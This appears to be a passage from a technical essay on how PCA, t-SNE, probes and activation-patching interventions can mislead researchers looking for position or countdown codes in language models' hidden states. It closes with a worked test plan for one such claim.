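The first two components draw a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely.

Colouring the points in a PCA plot of a random walk by step number shows the colours running in perfect order from one end of the arch to the other. This looks like a position code with a turning point halfway. The order is real in one sense, because the walk does move away from its starting point, but PCA fits the axes to that walk alone. A second random walk would form an equally neat arch on its own axes, but would shrink to a small blob on the first walk's axes. If a model encodes position consistently, different texts should follow the same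 curve. A PCA plot of a single text can't distinguish such a code from a random walk.

This mistake is also easy to make outside machine learning. Measurements of how strains of H3N2 influenza differ fit well into two dimensions, but this doesn't show that the virus can evolve in only two directions. In *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), Moore and Ahmed found that a high-dimensional random walk was consistent with the data, whereas a low-dimensional one was very unlikely to have produced them. Economists face the same problem when they look for common factors behind many drifting quantities. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few components explain nearly all the variation even when there are no common factors, and that the standard criteria for counting factors also select a few. Onatski and Wang advise researchers to repeat the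 analysis on the changes between time steps. For a random walk of 1,000 steps in a very high-dimensional space, each component of the changes would explain only about 0.1% of their variation.

An experiment with language models shows why the variance explained by a plot should be compared with that of a random walk. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector until a frozen model reproduced the first token of a text, then the first two, the first three and so on. They plotted the successive vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens along two components that explain 65.7% of the variance, which is less than the 76% that two components explain for a random walk. Across several model families, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of the variance, while a very long random walk needs just over 60.

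Tarasov and colleagues needed an average of 33.2 components to explain 99% of the variance for SmolLM2-1.7B and 82.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, the path in Llama was more complex than a random walk. Other learning rates led to equally good vectors that were nearly at right angles to the first ones, so the plotted path showed only a small part of the possible solutions.

Adding a pull towards a fixed point doesn't necessarily change the picture. Suppose each step first shrinks the state slightly:

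$$x_t=(1-\alpha)x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a 1,000-step random walk with a weak pull ($\alpha=0.0001$) looked almost the same as one with no pull. A stronger pull changes the plot, but in a high-dimensional space the state still moves outwards until the pull balances the random steps. It then wanders at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ step lengths from the centre (about seven for $\alpha=0.01$). So a short path that looks like steady travel may be subject to a pull, and a state can stay near an attracting point without ever returning to it. Either would be hard to recognise in plots of short stays like those in the length attractors.

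### Smooth signals and small delays

Hidden states often change gradually, and this can be enough to produce the same curves as a random walk. Dyer and Kording describe Shinn's 2023 finding that PCA tends to return oscillating components when signals vary smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the system oscillates. Shinn called these "phantom oscillations". The principal components of ordinary photographs are also waves, because neighbouring points tend to be similarly bright.

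Small delays can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) gives the example of many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. The response of neuron $i$, with strength $a_i$, is approximately

$$a_iz(t+\tau_i)\approx a_iz(t)+a_i\tau_iz'(t)$$

Without the shifts there would be one component. With them, PCA finds a second one that looks like the slope of the bell.

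Suppose each unit's activity follows a bell-shaped curve over time, with half the units peaking half a standard deviation early and the other half equally late. The second principal component then captures about 11% of the variance, and plotting it against the first produces a loop, even though each unit's activity only rises and falls. In a language model, units that respond to the end of a clause at slightly different tokens could produce such a loop, which one might mistake for a rotating clock. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a method designed to look for rotation, can also find rotations that do not exist.

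### Circles, arcs and ripples from similarity alone

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general result of this kind for word embedding models. These models, such as word2vec, give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words appear near each other. For the months of the year, that frequency depends mainly on how far apart two months are. March and May are related in much the same way as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount changes nothing. If the model has enough dimensions, the word vectors inherit the symmetry:

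$$w_i\cdot w_j=C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

They prove that the principal components of evenly spaced words are then waves. On a scale that closes on itself, like the months, the waves come in pairs of a sine and a cosine, and each pair draws a circle. On an open scale, like historical years, the curve stays open and the waves don't fit the range a whole number of times. When similarity falls off exponentially with distance, a wave with wavenumber $k$ has the amplitude

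$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which similarity fades. Slow waves are the largest, so the first two components show a circle or an arc, and the faster waves add ripples in higher dimensions.

For example, suppose the similarity between months halves with each month of separation, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The first two principal components then explain 44% of the variance and arrange the months in a circle. The next two explain 22% and go around a circle twice a year, and the two after that explain 13% and go around three times. This pattern can appear even if the model never calculates with months.

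A linear probe can also recover the position on the scale from a moderate number of these waves, and Karkada and colleagues prove that its error shrinks with more waves. The order in the plot, the smooth curve and the successful probe can all follow from the same pattern of similarities, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence.

The circular order of the months reflects real information about the calendar in the embeddings. Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics on months appearing together, and the circle remained in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Words like "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others, so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. The circle alone doesn't show how a model uses this information, though.

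The predicted shapes also matched hidden states in large language models, but the proof doesn't cover these models, whose vectors depend on context. "May", for instance, can be a month or a verb. When the context made clear that "May" meant the month, the months formed a better circle in later layers.

If neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 are similar, and the similarity depends mainly on the distance between positions, we should expect them to form a helix. The model could use this helix to track position, or the vectors may simply change smoothly from one position to the next. The ripples in Haiku's representation of character count have a similar mathematical origin, so the experiments that replaced one count with another are much better evidence of a counting mechanism than the ripples are.

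Hidden states may even trace such a curve when the model has learned nothing about position. The running averages that uniform attention produces at positions $s<t$ have a similarity of about $\sqrt{s/t}$, which depends only on the ratio of the positions. On a logarithmic scale, the similarity therefore depends only on distance and falls off exponentially, which is the case that Karkada and colleagues solved. PCA should arrange the averages from a single text along an arc if they are taken at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and scaled to equal length. As with the random walk, the arc for an unrelated text would lie in different directions.

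### What the undrawn directions can hide

A plot can also hide structure. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or unclear. At layer 18, the first two principal components explained 74.4% of the variance, but the categories did not form separate clusters in the plot. A linear probe on the full hidden states still distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). The probe is trained to separate the categories, whereas PCA finds the directions with the highest variance, which may not separate them.

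As with the length attractors, states that seem to stay still may be moving in directions outside the plot. For example, if a hidden state moves in a circle in its third and fourth components while the first two stay constant, a plot of the first two shows a single point.

Other evidence can sometimes confirm that a state has stopped moving. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) follows a process that repeatedly rewrites a text with a model that fills in missing words. In a PCA plot of sentence embeddings, the process seemed to get stuck in clusters. It really was stuck, because these clusters corresponded to the same sentence repeated over and over. But the paper warns that there may be further traps in the 766 dimensions the plot doesn't show.

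A feature that explains little of the variance can still be important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two independent features of its input, one easy and one hard, and did so perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so the variance partly reflected the order of learning.

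Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and for features at different positions in a sequence. This matters for stopping because the output layer can greatly amplify a small difference. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state varies with a standard deviation of 10, while another, $h_2$, is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half. Then $h_2$ accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. But if the EOS margin is $30h_2-1$, $h_2$ fully determines it, and the margin is 2 when $h_2$ is 0.1 and −4 when $h_2$ is −0.1. A plot of the first coordinate would not show this difference.

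### When a component measures only length

A principal component can explain nearly all the variance and still contain little of interest. Lee found that the first component at layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B explained 92.2% of the variance, but its correlation with the length of the hidden-state vector was 0.99995. With all the vectors scaled to the same length, the first component explained only 26.1%. Transformers normalise the residual stream before most calculations, which removes much of the difference in length, so the original component probably affected the model's calculations far less than its share of the variance suggests.

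The unusual first token can dominate a plot in the same way. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. The last 999 each lie about 10 units from their mean, and the first lies 1,000 units from that mean. The first token then accounts for about 91% of the variance, and the first principal component would mainly separate it from the rest. A reader could mistake this for a strong position signal, but leaving out the first token would change the plot completely.

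### Averages and refitted axes

Many plots of position show hidden states averaged over many texts instead of individual states. Averaging makes weak signals easier to find, but it also makes them look stronger than they are. Suppose position accounts for 1% of the variance in individual states and unrelated differences between texts account for the other 99%. Averaging 1,000 texts at each position cuts the unrelated variance to about 0.1% of the original total, so position now accounts for 91% of the variance in the averages. In several open models, three directions capture over 90% of the variance in states averaged by character count, but the count may account for a much smaller share of the variance in individual states.

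Averaging across texts can create a gradual change that occurs in no single text. For example, a unit might jump from 0 to 1 when a text reaches its conclusion. If the jump is equally likely at every token from 51 to 150, the unit's average rises by 0.01 per token over that range and looks like a counter. In each text, however, the unit only shows whether the conclusion has begun.

Plots are difficult to compare if each has its own axes. Lee fitted PCA separately at each of the four layers he plotted, so points move between the plots partly because the axes change. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so the same count may rise along the first component in one plot and fall along it in another. When two components have equal variance, like the first pair for the months, PCA can rotate them by any angle, so the starting point on the circle is arbitrary too.

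Separately trained networks, such as those Newman and colleagues trained with and without EOS, have no common axes, since unit 7 in one doesn't correspond to unit 7 in the other. If clusters look stretched in only one network's plot, the other network's clusters could also be stretched, but along a component that its plot leaves out.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Methods that bend the space have further problems. The most common are t-SNE and UMAP, which try to place points that are neighbours in the full space close together on the page. t-SNE gives each pair of points a neighbour probability based on their distance $d_{ij}$:

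$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It sets the width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions to match these probabilities as closely as possible.

t-SNE converts squared distances into probabilities, and adding the same number $c$ to every squared distance leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of each one shrink by the same factor, $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between two groups, so that points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances now differ by only 0.4%, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot for both datasets. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters,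 Provably*, use this fact to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot can also come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

For constructed sets of 200 points whose distances were almost all equal, changes of about 1% were enough to produce very different t-SNE plots. Adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. t-SNE also cannot show one point very far from all the others, so a hidden state as unusual as that of the first token may look ordinary.

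t-SNE does have some mathematical support. Earlier work proved that if the original clusters are compact and far enough apart, t-SNE will show them. The converse does not hold, so clusters in the plot don't prove that the data have strong clusters. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that t-SNE is better at showing clusters than continuous curves, a particular drawback when one is looking for a length manifold. For UMAP, they point to a 2023 study of single-cell data by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods strongly distort distances and often misrepresent neighbourhoods. A theoretical result from 2026 goes further and shows that any method with a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

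### When a curve marks something real

Not every arch is an artefact. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each network was trained on a fixed set of rules, and the size of the set differed between networks. A network could learn a general method that works for any rule or specialise in the rules from its training set. The researchers recorded the networks' outputs throughout training and applied PCA to the outputs of all the networks together, so that each network's path through training was plotted on the same axes.

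With a moderate number of rules, the path first bent towards the general method and then turned away towards the specialised one. Carroll and colleagues warn that such turns need not mean anything, because a random walk has one too. They treated this one as real because the networks' error on new rules, which is measured without PCA, reached its minimum and began to rise at around the same time. With 64 rules, the minimum came after 9,200 of 150,000 training steps. Networks with very few or very many rules took more direct paths on the same axes.

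Even here, the shape of the curve depended partly on the researchers' choices. Points spaced evenly through training gave a noticeably different curve from points concentrated near the beginning, although the networks were the same. The first component mostly tracked how far training had progressed, as expected for almost any process that develops over time. The researchers could interpret the turn because they had measured error independently, but this doesn't mean that every bend in the curve is meaningful.

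## Which tests can show that a model uses such a code?

When hidden states form an orderly curve, they could be following elapsed position, the remaining count or the fraction of the sequence already written. Sequences of one fixed length can't separate these quantities, but a mix of 10-token and 20-token sequences can:

| State | Elapsed position | Remaining count | Fraction completed |
|---|---|---|---|
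| step 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| step 5 of 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.25 |
| step 10 of 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| step 15 of 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

If the states encode the remaining count, step 5 of 10 should resemble step 15 of 20 more than step 5 of 20.

Two lengths aren't quite enough, because after step 10 only the long sequences continue, so elapsed position again determines the remaining count. With equal numbers of short and long sequences, a predictor that uses only the elapsed position has an average error of 3.3 tokens, against 4.6 for the best constant guess. Such a predictor could easily be mistaken for evidence of a weak code for the remaining count. A stricter test uses many lengths and compares only states at the same step.

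Varying the length doesn't help if the content signals the ending, as a phrase like "in conclusion" does. Putting such a phrase in a quotation early in a text, where the model continues for hundreds of tokens, can expose a probe that relies on it. *Beyond Decodability* offers a statistical check that reverses the usual probe by reconstructing hidden states from a list of known features, then leaving out one feature at a time. If the list includes the words themselves and leaving out the remaining count makes the reconstruction no worse, the words explain what the ordinary probe found. The check doesn't show which information the model uses.

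### What a probe has to beat

First, axes or probes fitted on some sequences must also work on others. Independent random walks fail this test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the plane that captures 76% of one long walk's variance captures about 0.05% of another's. The test must use whole sequences that were left out of the fitting, because neighbouring tokens in one text often have similar hidden states, so a probe fitted on one can also work on the other.

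A code that carries over to new sequences may still not result from training, since a causal mask alone makes position readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends repeating every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces the effect with an untrained BERT, in which several principal components correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews. Such correlations are likely when a search covers many layers and components. Testing ten components in each of 32 layers at a 5% significance threshold would produce an average of 16 significant correlations by chance.

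Probes can also learn a task by themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. On the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's score on the real labels is marginally higher, but it is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and random scores selectivity.

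The right control for a position code depends on which explanation one wants to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would succeed when patched in. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by reading position. One control task gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels among the states at each position. At the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes beat the second control, so they were using more than position. A similar control for stopping would shuffle the counts of remaining steps among states at the same step. A probe that relies only on elapsed position would do just as well with the shuffled counts.

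Merzouk and colleagues instead shuffled the counts within each answer. On Llama's GSM8K answers, this raised the probe's error from 34.5 to 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the same number. The probe therefore tracks progress through an answer, but it could be combining elapsed position with a guess at the total length. Their countdown baseline tests that possibility more directly.

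For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) turns the comparison into a single score:

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

Merzouk and colleagues also shuffled counts across answers, which gave an error of 66.5 tokens and so a score of 0.48. But a poor score doesn't always mean a poor probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the hidden state may itself contain the information needed for the control task. A probe can easily learn random labels for words from a state that identifies the word, and the same is true for positions.

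A claim about a particular plane also needs a comparison with other planes. Dräger removed the average effect of each written symbol from the $\tanh$ networks' states and computed the top two principal components from separate sequences. These components predicted the number of remaining steps with an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.98, better than any of 32 random planes in each network. But random planes are a fairly weak baseline, because most of them capture little of the variance. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, a random plane captures about 0.05% on average, whereas the top two components may capture more than half. Comparing planes with similar variance is fairer, especially before deleting them.

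### Removing and replacing the code

Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a hidden state onto the plane, and $\mu$ the average state. Ablation erases whatever the plane says about an individual state:

$$h'=h-P(h-\mu)$$

If the model then stops at the wrong time, it depended on something in the plane, which could be the count or other information stored there. If the model still stops on time, it may have a second copy of the count. For example, if a model keeps two identical countdowns and stops when either reaches zero, removing one doesn't change when it stops. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a basic difficulty for causal methods.

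Substitution is a stronger test because it makes a numerical prediction. Researchers replace the plane's contents with those of a state from another run:

$$h'=h+P(h_{\text{source}}-h)$$

The model should then write exactly as many tokens as the source run had left. The reverse swap should delay the other run's ending by the same number of steps. A change that only makes EOS more likely might bring the ending forward, but it would be unlikely to end the output at the right step in both directions over many pairs. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of substitutions after which the model behaves as predicted.

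Tests should score timing separately from content. In two of Dräger's controls, the network stopped on time in about half the runs even though it had lost the symbols it was supposed to copy. An intervention that changes when the output ends without changing its words is much better evidence for a distinct code.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

A substitution can produce a state that the model never reaches by itself. Suppose the model represents counts as points on a circle of radius 1, with one count at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and represents no count. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates has this effect for almost every shape,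 given enough pairs of states. They also find unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention on language models. Such states are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also trigger computations that play no role in normal operation.

Steering has a similar weakness. A coordinate could be zero in every ordinary run but have a large weight in the EOS score. Adding to it would end the text at once, even though the model never uses it to end a text in ordinary runs. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their steering experiment leaves this kind of question open. Answering it would require removing or exchanging the variation that occurs naturally along the direction.

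Exchanging natural values isn't completely safe either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but never varies, so only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third unit. If the current input is 9 and the source input is 3, the hidden state becomes $(6,-3,9)$ and the output is $-6+9=3$. The output matches the source input exactly because the difference in the first unit activates the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

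The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, a method based on gradient descent, to find a direction that would make the model prefer "John" when patched. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

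| What they patched | MLP activations in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and patching the whole vector had no such effect. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results. Makelov and colleagues therefore advise searching in the residual stream, since everything written at a token position passes through it.

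Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a correct explanation. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction for the third unit in the three-unit network, only 20% of the effect remained. But this figure depends on leaving the resulting vector shorter. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect, but the misleading direction also has its full effect after rescaling. So in this tiny network the test can't separate good directions from bad ones, with or without rescaling.

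Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent partial effect matters because several components contribute to the answer. Their deeper disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They may be right, but a claim that a model uses a countdown to stop is about its ordinary runs, so a pathway that is inactive in all of those runs can't support it.

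In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models to test how well researchers can detect the problem. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. When distributed alignment search ran on models with easily visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. Measuring the distance between a patched state and the nearest natural state didn't expose the pathways, and on that task the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural states than the other patches were.

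Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later unit to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified misleading successes well when individual units had left their range, but often poorly when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one task, under a search that excluded the most likely directions. The risk seems small for simple patches and greater for directions that an optimiser has chosen because they work. More flexible searches are riskier still. As Liu and Chen note, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a sufficiently expressive mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

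### Testing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a recurrent network reads a four-letter pattern and a number from 10 to 30. With no further input, it repeats the pattern until it has written that many letters, then writes EOS. Someone plots its hidden states and claims that a two-dimensional subspace encodes the number of letters left to write.

The first test is to fit the plane on half of the patterns and test it on the other half, using only states at step 5. Between 5 and 25 letters remain at that step, so always guessing 15 gives an average error of 5.2. If a probe on the plane does no better, the claim is wrong, and the plot probably showed elapsed position. If random planes with similar variance do equally well, the count is not specific to this plane. If a single direction does as well as the plane here and in the later tests, the code isn't two-dimensional.

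The next test compares step 9 of 15 with step 19 of 25. Both have six letters left, so their states should lie at nearly the same point in the plane, much closer together than states with six and seven left. If they don't, the plane encodes something else, possibly the requested length on one axis and the elapsed position on the other. That code would pass most of the remaining tests, because length minus position gives the number of letters left.

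The next test is to hold the hidden state's coordinates in the plane at their average values while the network generates a sequence. If the network still stops on time, it doesn't depend on this plane, and the claim can hold only in a weaker form, with a second copy of the code elsewhere.

For the substitution, take a run at step 5 of 20 and replace the plane's contents with those from step 9 of 15. Each hypothesis predicts a different ending:

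| What the plane contains | Letters still to come | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 15 | 20 |
| remaining count (6) | 6 | 11 |
| fraction completed (0.6) | 8 | 13 |
| requested length (15) | 10 | 15 |
| elapsed position (9) | 11 | 16 |

Any consistent result other than 11 refutes the claim. The network should also continue its own pattern. If it switches to the source's letters or starts making mistakes, the plane contains content as well as a count.

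The reverse substitution keeps the plane and replaces everything else with values from the source. The network should then write the source's letters but continue for 15 more letters. If it stops after six, the count that controls stopping lies outside the plane.

The final check is whether the substitution worked through a dormant pathway, meaning one the network doesn't normally use. After the first substitution, the network's later states should resemble those that follow step 5 of an ordinary 11-letter run with the same pattern. If they don't, and the early ending disappears when every unit is kept within its usual range, the substitution worked through a dormant pathway.

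In a transformer, a single substitution can fail even if the claim is true, because the model may recompute the count from the earlier text at the next token. Replacing the plane at every step avoids this, but then the experimenter supplies the countdown, so success would show that the model reads a remaining count from the plane, not that it updates the count itself.
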